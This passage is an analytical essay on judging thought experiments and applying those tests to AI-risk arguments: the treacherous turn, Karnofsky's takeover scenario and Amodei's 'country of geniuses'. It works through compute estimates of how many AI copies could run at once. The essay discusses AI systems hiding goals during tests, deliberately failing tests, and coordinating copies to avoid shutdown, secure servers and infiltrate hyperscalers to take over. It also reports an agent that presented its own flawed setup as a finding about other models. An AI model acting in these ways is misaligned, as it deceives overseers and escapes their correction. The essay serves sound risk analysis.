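An argument written as a list of premises can still depend on an intuition pump. Searle stated the Chinese Room argument in three premises: programs consist only of formal rules for handling symbols, minds have thoughts that mean something, and formal rules are not enough to produce meaning. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had rejected all three in 1987, on the readings the argument needs. Searle said he had reread the 1987 chapter and found no serious attempt to attack them. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It feels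 obvious to many readers because they picture a man in a room who doesn't understand Chinese, so they still have to examine the story.

*Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) raises a related objection to Norton, arguing that by his own empiricist standards the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense. This seems right, and it limits the first test, because writing out the premises shows where evidence has to come from but doesn't supply any.

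### Turn the knobs

*The Mind's I* (1981), a collection that Hofstadter and Dennett edited, reprinted Searle's article with a commentary by Hofstadter. He treated the Chinese Room as one setting of a machine for generating thought experiments, with about five knobs that control the simulation's material, its accuracy (whether it copies a brain atom by atom, neuron by neuron, or only at the level of ideas), its physical size, who is inside doing the work, and how fast they work.

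Other settings produce different stories, such as one by the philosopher John Haugeland in which a woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon instead stimulates each neuron just when its neighbour would have. Hofstadter then changed the story by enlarging the brain to the size of the Earth and slowing everything down, so that a human-sized demon could do the job at a human pace.

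| Knob | Chinese Room | Haugeland's demon | Enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Accuracy | Concepts and ideas | Firing of single neurons | Firing of single neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Who is inside | A man | A tiny demon | A human-sized demon |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | As fast as a living brain needs | A human pace |

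Searle accepted that the woman in Haugeland's story understands what she says, although the demon doesn't. Hofstadter thought this conceded the point, because the demon does all the work, as the man does in the Chinese room, yet this time Searle judged understanding by the whole system. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 that he had conceded nothing. He argued that the woman still has a brain, that brains have the causal powers that produce understanding, and that the demon merely restores those powers. To make the point, he changed the material himself, imagining a computer built from millions or billions of old beer cans, with levers and windmills, which runs a program for simulating thirst until a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. He expected nobody to believe that this computer was thirsty.

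A change of judgment is a bad sign only if the knob ought not to matter. On Searle's theory the material should matter, so he can accept different verdicts about neurons and beer cans. But he says that size and speed are irrelevant, and they affect how easy it is to think of the whole system as somebody. Hofstadter remarks that the room would produce about one answer per century, with luck. If each answer took a billion operations at three seconds each, it would take 95 years. It is hard to feel that one is in conversation with something so slow. If a reader becomes less confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese when the replies arrive immediately, part of that confidence came from the room's slowness, which both sides consider irrelevant.

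Searle's angriest complaint was that the commentary had misquoted his "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". He called this a fabrication, noted that it appeared five times and said that the reply to his argument depended on it. In The New York Review of Books that June, Dennett apologised for what he said was an accident and added that correcting it would not require changing another word or comma. Searle disagreed, because the misquotation made him seem to have imagined a small program. His annoyance was justified, but *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* recounts that Dennett later saw support for the point about knobs in the suggestion that so small a change of wording could determine whether the thought experiment worked.

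Testing an intuition pump by varying its details has two weaknesses. Philosophers who do this usually report only their own reactions, and they tend to know in advance which reaction would support their view. More seriously, a judgment can stay the same through every variation and still be wrong. For centuries people would have said that a heavier body falls faster, whether it was lead or stone and whether it fell from a tower or a cliff.

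### Departures from reality

Some philosophers vary the details of a thought experiment until it is very far from reality. Dennett's example is a cow that gives birth to something identical, atom for atom, to a shark. He thinks the question of whether it is a shark is too silly to deserve an answer, and he proposes as a rule of thumb that a thought experiment's usefulness is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality".

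Taken literally, the rule would count against a productive thought experiment in physics. At sixteen, Einstein imagined running fast enough to catch up with a beam of light. Nobody can do that, as Brown points out, but the case exposed a real conflict. In Maxwell's theory, light exists only while its electric and magnetic fields keep changing, but a runner who kept pace with the beam should find them frozen. Einstein changed only the runner's speed and kept the theory he was examining intact. The cow story, by contrast, removes the biology that gives the word "shark" its meaning.

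Whether the rule is fair to arguments about AI, which are often about systems nobody has built, depends on what counts as a departure from reality. A million copies of a program break no law of nature. If any difference from the present world counted against a story, nobody could reason about a new technology before it arrived. The rule would also always favour whoever expected the least change, even though a story in which AI stops improving tomorrow may depart further from reality than one in which it keeps improving.

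A better version of the rule would count only departures from reality that affect the conclusion, and would be lenient towards those that people can approach gradually. Galileo ignored friction, but an experimenter can keep polishing a surface and see what the results approach as friction falls. Similarly, a company can run ten copies of a model, then a hundred, then a thousand. A mind far beyond any human one does worse by this standard, because researchers can study each improvement but may learn little about the last from the early ones.

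### Build the opposite story

Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that support contradictory conclusions. One of the oldest pairs concerns whether space is infinite. The ancient philosopher Archytas imagined going to the edge of a finite universe and stretching out a stick. If the stick goes through, there is space beyond the edge. If something blocks it, the obstacle must also be in space. Either way, space seems to have no end.

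Aristotle argued that the universe is finite. In his thought experiment, an infinitely long pointer turns on its axis some distance from an infinite straight line. The pointer doesn't touch the line while the two are parallel, but it does once it has turned by any angle at all. There is no first angle at which they touch, because they would already have touched at half that angle. Aristotle took this to be absurd and concluded that nothing infinite can turn. Since he believed that the universe rotates, he inferred that it must be finite.

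One of these conclusions must be true, yet neither story supports it. Brown notes that mathematicians can now describe a space that is finite but has no edge, as a circle is finite but has no end, so the traveller with the spear would never reach a boundary. And the lack of a first angle is no more absurd than the lack of a smallest positive number. An opposing story is therefore useful mainly for showing where to look for a mistake. It doesn't make the two conclusions equally likely or show which side is wrong.

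For the treacherous turn, the opposite story might begin with a small child who has just discovered lying and denies eating the chocolate that is all over her face. In this story, the first AI to see the advantage of deceiving its makers will be about as bad at it as she is, so they will catch it and then know what to look for. Bostrom allows that there may be a revealing moment when an AI first conceives of deception, but he thinks that it might then quickly cover its tracks. Almost the only difference between the two stories is how long an AI takes to become good at deception after its first attempt. Neither story would have made this difference obvious on its own, and researchers can try to measure how long it takes.

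### Collect the whole reference class

Thought experiments in physics have an impressive reputation, and their defenders usually cite Galileo and Einstein. Norton points out that supporters of almost every scientific theory, including profoundly false ones, have found thought experiments in its favour. An estimate of the method's reliability would have to include the ones that favoured false theories.

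The cases cited inside an argument may also be selected to favour its conclusion. A writer who fears a treacherous turn may mention generals who served loyally until they had an army and then seized the state. To estimate how often trusted people turn, the writer would also have to count the generals who had armies and went home. If the three usurpers a writer names are the only ones among three hundred such commanders, the rate is 1%. A sceptic who cites technologies that passed their safety tests and proved harmless must likewise include those that passed and caused harm. Matthew Barnett raises a similar objection, that the analogies in AI risk arguments are chosen selectively.

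It helps to define the reference class before looking at how its cases turned out, but with AI the choice of class often determines the answer. Deliberate deception looks extremely rare if AI is compared with all the software that engineers have ever tested, but normal if it is compared with ambitious people in captivity. Bartha's conditions are the best available guide to choosing a class, because a class is informative only if whatever produced the outcome in its members could also be at work in the new case. If several classes meet these conditions but give very different rates, the estimate should be a wide range.

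### Put numbers on each step

Adding numbers to an intuition pump can shift the debate from whether something is possible to how much it matters. Suppose engineers test a hundred AI systems, ten of which have harmful goals, and all ninety harmless ones pass. The value of the tests depends on how many of the ten with harmful goals also pass.

| Harmful systems that pass | All systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are harmful |
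|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 95 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 92 | 2.2% |

In the first row, all the dangerous systems are perfect deceivers, and the tests provide no information. In the last row, the tests cut the risk to less than a quarter of its original level. These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides need to argue about. The claim that deception is possible only rules out a zero in the first column.

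The main danger is that correct arithmetic can lend credibility to a bad extrapolation. Another of Norton's examples concerns a helicopter rotor that pushes down a mass m of air each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. If an engineer doubles the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If she also halves its speed of rotation, the air moves half as fast and the rotor shifts 2m of it each second. The lift is then

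2m × v/2 = mv,

exactly as before, while the power required has halved. She could repeat this for ever. At the end of the process stands an infinitely large rotor that doesn't move, uses no power and holds the helicopter up. Every finite step is sound, but a motionless rotor gives no lift at any size. What stays true through each of a series of steps needn't be true at the end of it, and this is worth remembering when a story about AI multiplies speed, numbers or intelligence over and over.

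### Derive a prediction

In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to metal points. Franklin didn't know whether lightning was attracted to them too, but he thought it probable given the other resemblances, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Lightning rods have since shown that he was right.

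Dennett applies a similar standard to the intuition that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with experience at all. He admits that the intuition is powerful and that he can't prove it wrong. He objects that it yields no striking predictions and explains nothing otherwise baffling, so nobody can build on it.

The treacherous turn would be in the same position if its supporters counted every observation in its favour, treating misbehaviour in a test as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence that the system is hiding something. But the written-out premises have consequences that could turn out false. A system that hides harmful goals during tests should behave differently when it has reason to believe nobody is testing it. Researchers can give the same model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results.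 And if skill at deception grows gradually, weaker systems should sometimes try to deceive and fail.

A negative result is weaker evidence if the system could have detected that it was being tested. Nobody can safely test the last step, in which the AI becomes too strong to stop, so people have to rely on evidence about the earlier steps. If sceptics refuse to worry until somebody has observed a takeover, their proof will come too late to prevent it.

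### Ask what else the reasoning would prove

If a pattern of reasoning leads from true premises to a false conclusion in one case, it can't be trusted in another. For example, having the same colour, among swans, has the same logical structure as being congruent, among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups. If shared structure were enough for an inference, we could conclude that congruent lines probably gather in groups too, which is false.

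Danaher applies this test to the treacherous turn through a comparison with theology. One old argument against God's existence is that a perfectly good and all-powerful being would not permit suffering that serves no greater good. The philosopher William Rowe's example was a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that the suffering may only seem pointless, because God could have reasons beyond human understanding. Critics answer that this reasoning proves too much. By the same logic, a believer who found an injured child tied to a tree would not know whether to help, since that suffering might also serve some hidden good.

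Danaher argues that Bostrom's reply to people who trust safety tests has a similar structure. Bostrom says that a superintelligence could have plans beyond human understanding, so people can't infer that an AI is benign because it seems benign. He adds that an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide its abilities. By this reasoning, Danaher suggested in 2015, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be biding its time. He compared the resulting doubt to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. He thinks this doubt reveals an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, meaning that outlandish scenarios are given great importance merely because they are possible.

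Danaher then offers a second possible conclusion. If people really can't judge what a superintelligence would do, Bostrom isn't worried enough, and the right response is to shut down AI research and hope that no AI has already made the treacherous turn. Danaher declines to choose between the two conclusions, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI risk can survive his criticism.

His choice of endings shows that the test is limited, because a determined believer can accept the unwelcome conclusion. But someone who accepts the possibility of a treacherous turn can still trust tests partly. In the example of the hundred systems, trusting tests completely corresponds to none of the harmful systems passing, and ignoring tests corresponds to all of them passing, with many possibilities in between. The reasoning also applies to Watson only if Watson could recognise a test and plan around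 it. Its engineers had good grounds for thinking that it couldn't, based on how they had built it as well as how it behaved. Such grounds are weaker, and suspicion is more reasonable, for a more capable system whose makers understand its workings less well. Bostrom's suggestion that a system might hide its abilities does weaken evidence about those abilities, but a system can't hide them until it has become good at hiding.

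Possibility is too low a standard, and certainty would be an absurdly high one when a mistake could be permanent. Danaher allows in a footnote that a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough to take seriously, given the stakes. A story that shows only that an outcome is possible doesn't establish a risk of even 5%.

### How far a story should move a belief

Bayes's rule gives a measure of how strongly any piece of evidence supports a conclusion. It is simplest in terms of odds:

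new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose someone gives a conclusion a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, a probability still under 12%.

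A gripping story is usually weak evidence for its conclusion. If many skilled writers each tried to make a conclusion about AI feel obvious, perhaps 90% would succeed when the conclusion is true and 75% when it is false. A success would then be 1.2 times as likely if the conclusion is true. Stories that favour the sceptic are also weak evidence. A joke that is 1.2 times as likely to work if the risk is unreal should lower a 10% estimate of the risk to about 8.5%.

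Strictly speaking, the rule applies only when people learn new facts, and on Norton's account a thought experiment supplies none. People can still learn from a thought experiment if it reveals a consequence of what they already knew, as Galileo's did. In that case, the support for the conclusion comes from the premises and the inference, and a plain statement of them should persuade a reader just as much.

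Someone who has read five stories that share a bridging premise should be only slightly more confident than someone who has read one. The stories are not independent evidence, because they all fail if the premise is false. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise a probability of 10% to about 22%.

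## What follows if an AI can run many copies of a skilled person?

The story of the engineer copied a million times has two versions that need different bridging premises. In the first, a million instances of a model run side by side, each on its own share of the hardware. In the second, one agent simulates a million experts in its own thinking, as a person might ask herself what her lawyer would say. The second version is much weaker, but the two are easy to confuse because both seem to give the AI a million experts.

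### Experts inside one mind

If an agent really works through an expert's reasoning, its own hardware has to perform every step. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough estimate of the computation this takes, measured in tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which comes to 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

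An agent that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.64 million tokens a day. That is enough to simulate between one and eleven experts, with little or no time left for the agent's own thoughts. Simulating a million experts would take between 93,000 and 930,000 streams of text at the same speed. Simulating them within one agent would therefore take about as much hardware as running them as separate copies.

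The agent could save computation by guessing each expert's conclusion without working through the reasoning, but the guess would be only as good as the agent's model of that expert. An average chess player who imagines a grandmaster advising her gets only the moves she thinks a grandmaster would choose. If she could reliably find the real grandmaster's moves this way, she would already be playing at that level.

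Imagining an expert can still help. Someone who asks herself what a sceptical colleague would object to may notice a problem she had overlooked, and a language model may use some of its knowledge only when it takes on a particular role. But as Norton argues about thought experiments, thinking can only transform what the thinker already knows. A simulated virologist can't report the result of an experiment that the agent has never heard of. Agreement among a thousand simulated experts is also weak evidence, because one mind produced all their opinions.

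Copies running side by side also share blind spots, since they come from the same trained model. But each can read different files or run a different experiment, and learn something the others don't know. The serious arguments about the power of AI are about copies like these.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) for people who doubt that superintelligence is possible, or that it would have the extraordinary powers of hacking, persuasion and invention that Bostrom described. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument goes roughly like this:

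1. Someone builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely from a computer could do.
2. Training this AI takes far more computation than running it, so its developer can use the same computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money, obtain more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until their numbers and resources rival humanity's.
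4. The copies coordinate with one another against humans.
5. They secure enough servers and property that humans can't shut them all down.
6. A coordinated population with human-like skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat humanity.
7. So AIs no more capable than humans could defeat humanity.

Line 4 is an assumption, since Karnofsky only asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that behave this way. Line 6 is the bridging premise, and he supports it with another intuition pump, in which a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet tries to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should be worried about them, and therefore about a large population of AIs without bodies.

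This is a good way to show that an enemy doesn't need to be physically present to do harm. But people on another planet have their own food and electricity, and nobody on Earth can switch them off. The AI copies would run on servers that humans own, at least to begin with. A reader who pictures the distant planet has therefore accepted line 5 without noticing, although it is one of the hardest lines to defend. Karnofsky defends it separately, in an appendix about how AIs could avoid shutdown.

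### Where the 320 million copies come from

Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation that advanced AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computation would then be enough to run a single copy for

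10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 320 million years. The developer could instead run 320 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky points out that the resulting number of copies is over a thousand times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, over a hundred times the number in the US armed forces including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion. He treats this number as a starting point because the copies could pay for more hardware.

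The count depends entirely on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, as the report's central estimate implies, the same training run would correspond to only 32 million copies. Karnofsky adds, however, that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a higher count than his.

### Redoing the sum with real hardware

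The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each copy needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumes, the same number of operations could run about 160,000 copies for a year, or one two-thousandth of his figure.

The result is very different for all the AI chips in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s at the start of 2026. In its study of OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 480,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day when running models, after allowing for their large unused capacity. That is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, enough for 2.4 of Karnofsky's copies. The whole stock could therefore run about 36 million copies at once.

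Computing capacity is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reported that raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. Even at the slower rate, 36 million copies at the start of 2026 would become about 94 million a year later.

Nobody knows whether a human-level copy would need the 10¹⁴ operations a second that these sums assume. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. A model like that would have to write about 170 to 1,000 tokens a second to use as much computation as Karnofsky assumed.

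A more direct method is to count how many sessions of an existing model the hardware can run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did this for the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, given the expected supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. They counted each continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million agents at once. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and those agents would work as many hours as eight billion people.

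| Hardware | Assumed cost of one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's imagined training run | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 320 million for a year |
| Grok 4's training run | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 160,000 for a year |
| All AI chips at the start of 2026 | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 36 million at once |
| Chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | One session of a frontier model | 33 to 171 million at once |
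| The same chips | One session of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion at once |

The last two rows are projections, and delays in building data centres could postpone them. Still, 140 to 700 million people is 3% to 14% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's 6% falls within this range, although he was writing about 2036. His number seemed fantastic in 2022 and now looks fairly ordinary. But he counted the copies that a single developer could run, each able to do any remote job, whereas Li and Bye counted working hours across everyone's chips and noted that the quality of agents' work varies.

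How many workers a set of chips can replace also depends heavily on what counts as a worker. Epoch AI's 2025 study estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5 was producing as many tokens as 80 million people. Counting the tokens GPT-5 needs to do a person's daily work instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gave about 100,000 workers for the same hardware.

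### Amodei's country of geniuses

Karnofsky's copies are about as able as skilled people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine a much more capable AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Karnofsky is married to the company's president. Amodei's imagined AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and giving people instructions, and it can work by itself for weeks. Its developer could use the training hardware to run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

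He then turns the summary into a story. Suppose that a real country appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people who were all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. What should the national security adviser of a major state worry about? Amodei lists five things:

- the country might be hostile;
- terrorists might hire its people, if they were willing to follow anyone's orders;
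- a dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power;
- it might put much of the world out of work even if it was peaceful;
- the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways that nobody foresaw.

Only the first of these requires misalignment, so someone certain that AI will always obey its users still has reason to worry about the second and third.

Amodei acknowledges that the physical world, or the software that the instances use, may respond too slowly for them to benefit fully from their speed. He also notes that they have no bodies, although they could control existing robots and laboratory equipment. He calls the analogy with a country imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from completely obedient to "strange and alien". He also acknowledges that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects.

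Amodei's numbers vary widely. He mentions millions of instances in one place and 50 million people in another, and he describes AI as 10 to 100 times faster than humans, as hundreds of times faster, and as able to take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. A million instances at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people, while 50 million at a hundred times human speed do as much as five billion. The phrase "country of geniuses" fits both totals, though one is 500 times the other. Either is large enough to alarm a security adviser, which is all Amodei needs, but the phrase is too imprecise for estimating how much such a country would achieve.

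### Turning the knobs

**Number.** If the AI could never run more than a thousand copies, the threat would be like that of a medium-sized company of skilled criminals. But Karnofsky doesn't think there have to be many copies at the start. If people deliberately ran very few human-level AIs, the world's other computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI might break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more servers. So the conclusion depends much more on whether the copies can multiply than on how many there are at the start.

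**Speed.** Developers can run fewer copies to make each one faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The fast copies could get through a year's worth of consecutive steps in about a week, while the slower ones could work on 50 times as many separate problems. Karnofsky's argument works even if the copies think at human speed. Speed matters more for Amodei's security adviser, who may need time to notice what is happening and respond.

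The conclusion depends heavily on whether the copies share goals. In Karnofsky's story, nearly all of them want the same thing and are willing to fight for it together. If half of them sided with humans instead, the hostile half would face an equally large and skilled population of AIs, as well as every human government.

Copies of one model share the same training, which is a reason to expect similar goals. But Amodei writes that models show different personalities or behaviour in different circumstances. If one copy has spent a month negotiating a contract for a company, and another has done the same for its competitor, the two may not act as a team. Even if the copies share a goal, it might be harmless.

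In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky himself suggested that a large population of AIs might in a few months do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research on making AI safe (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). Safe AIs might then keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. This story and the takeover story involve the same number of copies, so the number alone is no reason to favour either.

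**Access to equipment.** Humans would find it much easier to stop copies in a sealed data centre than copies that already ran factories, bank accounts and military drones. Karnofsky expects people to hand over this access willingly because it will be profitable. He also thinks AIs could obtain a safe "headquarters" by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by taking over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

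He suggests that a fairly modest amount of secure property could house a huge population. The figures for real hardware don't support this yet. If AIs secretly controlled 1% of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026, they could run about 360,000 copies of him. That would be a formidable criminal organisation, but far smaller than humanity. The number will rise as hardware and software improve. In the year that Li studied, the number of agents that could run on a given amount of raw computing power grew about 1.8 times. At that pace, 360,000 copies would become about six million in five years, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

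Who owns the hardware also matters. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these companies noticed a takeover attempt in time, they could cut off most of the hardware without anyone else's agreement. But AIs that deceived or infiltrated all five would gain access to that same hardware.

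**Opposition from other AIs.** The first company to build a human-level AI will not control all the computing power. As Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, the top developers don't use much of it today, though OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than the industry as a whole. If one developer's copies turned hostile with a tenth of the world's hardware, and loyal AIs ran on the rest, the loyal ones would outnumber them by nine to one. (Much of that hardware currently runs image generators, recommendation systems and other programs that would be no help in a fight.)

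Karnofsky replies that such a balance of power is not reassuring if the AIs side with one another instead of with their owners, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. Amodei argues that this might happen because AI companies use similar training methods, and perhaps only a few underlying models, so their methods could fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of producing a hostile AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If all the failures have a single shared cause, it is 10%. Amodei adds that even a small number of hostile AIs could do great damage if the available weapons favoured attackers.

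The starting number of copies and their speed therefore matter much less than most versions of the argument suggest. The conclusion requires that AIs can multiply on hardware that humans can't switch off, and that most of them, including those built by rival companies, end up on the same side.

### Objections to the copies argument

An employer who received a million new workers tomorrow couldn't use them, because someone would have to decide what each of them should do, in what order, and who should check the results. This objection is strongest against the idea that a developer could turn on hundreds of millions of copies and immediately get the output of hundreds of millions of employees. Karnofsky says little about it beyond a footnote where he suggests that AIs could coordinate by email. Two better answers are that companies will probably add AI workers over several years and that some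 copies could manage others. But a secret conspiracy would be even harder to manage than a company, because its members would have to hide their messages and keep doing their ordinary jobs.

Many valuable things also need more than thought. A new drug has to go through clinical trials and regulatory approval, which often takes more than ten years, and a new machine needs prototypes, parts and a factory. In the interview, Karnofsky accepted that progress would be uneven and expected a huge jump only on the "less bottlenecked fronts". The routes to power in his essay begin with things that AIs can do entirely through a computer, such as trading, finding security holes and persuading people. The objection therefore weakens forecasts of sudden abundance more than it weakens the claim that AIs could begin a takeover. It is stronger against the later stages of a takeover, when the AIs need robots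 and weapons.

Rival states also make the outcome harder to predict. A government that expected its enemy to gain hundreds of millions of skilled workers would act, perhaps by stealing the model, sabotaging the data centres or rushing to build its own AI with fewer precautions. This makes it less likely that one population of copies would grow without opposition. But governments might also build fortified data centres with their own power supplies and armed guards to protect their AI from foreign attack. AIs that later turned against their owners could use those sites as well-defended bases. It isn't clear that competition between states makes the outcome safer.

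Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying, but he doubts they would be enough to alert people to the danger in time. He compares this to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. That is true of the uprisings that took governments by surprise, but to judge how much protection warnings give, we would also have to count the much less famous plots that the authorities discovered early.

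The political scientist Henry Farrell criticised the image of a country of geniuses in his newsletter, *Programmable Mutter*, after Amodei first used it in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Companies already buy computing power as they need it, and Farrell thinks Amodei imagines them buying creative intelligence the same way, which Farrell calls "genius-as-a-service". He objects that language models imitate reasoning without really doing it, and that making them bigger is unlikely to change this. He predicted that investors would soon realise their mistake and that the perceived value of the technology would crash.

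So far, the evidence is against this prediction. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the best engineers he had met were handing over almost all of their coding to AI. In October 2026, Li and Bye wrote that the leading developers' revenues were growing fivefold a year. As long as the models produce the proofs and the programs, it doesn't matter here whether they "really" reason, just as it doesn't matter whether the Chinese Room really understands Chinese.

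Farrell's comparison with a tap is still a useful warning. Tap water is the same whatever people use it for, and twice as much fills twice as many baths, but intelligence may not work like that. Farrell mentions Ramani and Wang's argument that bottlenecks will remain however good the AI is, and their argument doesn't depend on his doubts about language models. Karnofsky doesn't need his copies to be geniuses, but he counts them as if skilled work added up as simply as water does.

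### What survives

A conditional version of the possibility claim is still defensible. If hundreds of millions of AIs could do any remote job, were united against humans and controlled hardware that nobody could switch off, they could probably take control of the world, and no law of nature prevents these conditions from being met. Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction. In the interview, Karnofsky said it was "really unclear" whether everyone would die even if AIs with their own values took over, because the AIs might have to give up very little to let humans live well on one planet.

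Neither writer derives a probability of takeover, and Amodei writes that nothing in his essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He also rejects the view that AIs will inevitably seek power, which he calls a vague argument with many hidden assumptions. He does give a rough probability for the power step, saying that the country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. In support, he cites the same worry about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. It was reasonable to fear both, but neither took over the world, so they are poor evidence that a powerful country that tries is likely to succeed.

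Karnofsky thinks anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should worry even before considering why they might try, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". This is a good reason to investigate what AIs will want.

The claim about headcount has fairly good support, because chips shipped by the end of 2027 could plausibly run tens or hundreds of millions of agents. The claim about what those agents could achieve has much less support, because neither essay explains how to estimate results from the number of copies. Going from one million copies to a hundred million would multiply output by a hundred if output grew in proportion to copies, but only by four if each tenfold increase in copies doubled output.

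## Do real teams of AI agents add up as the copies argument supposes?

The claim that a thousand copies can do the work of a thousand people depends on two assumptions: that one copy can do one person's job, and that the copies' work adds up. Researchers can already test both with AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

### One copy and one job

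Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading AI models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

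A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Agents are improving quickly, though. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest score by any agent rose from 2.5% of projects when the index came out to 15.8% later. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt.

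These results show that it is too early to count each of today's agents as a professional. They don't refute Karnofsky, whose headcount assumes AIs that can do any remote job. Adding more of today's agents may not help either. If every copy misses the same third of the requirements, a thousand copies will produce drafts with the same gaps. Copies could check one another's drafts, but they may not notice requirements they all missed.

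### Dividing one job among many

Suppose that each copy really is as good as a skilled person. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a team can gain by dividing up a job. Let s be the share of the job that is serial, meaning that its steps have to follow one another. If n workers divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

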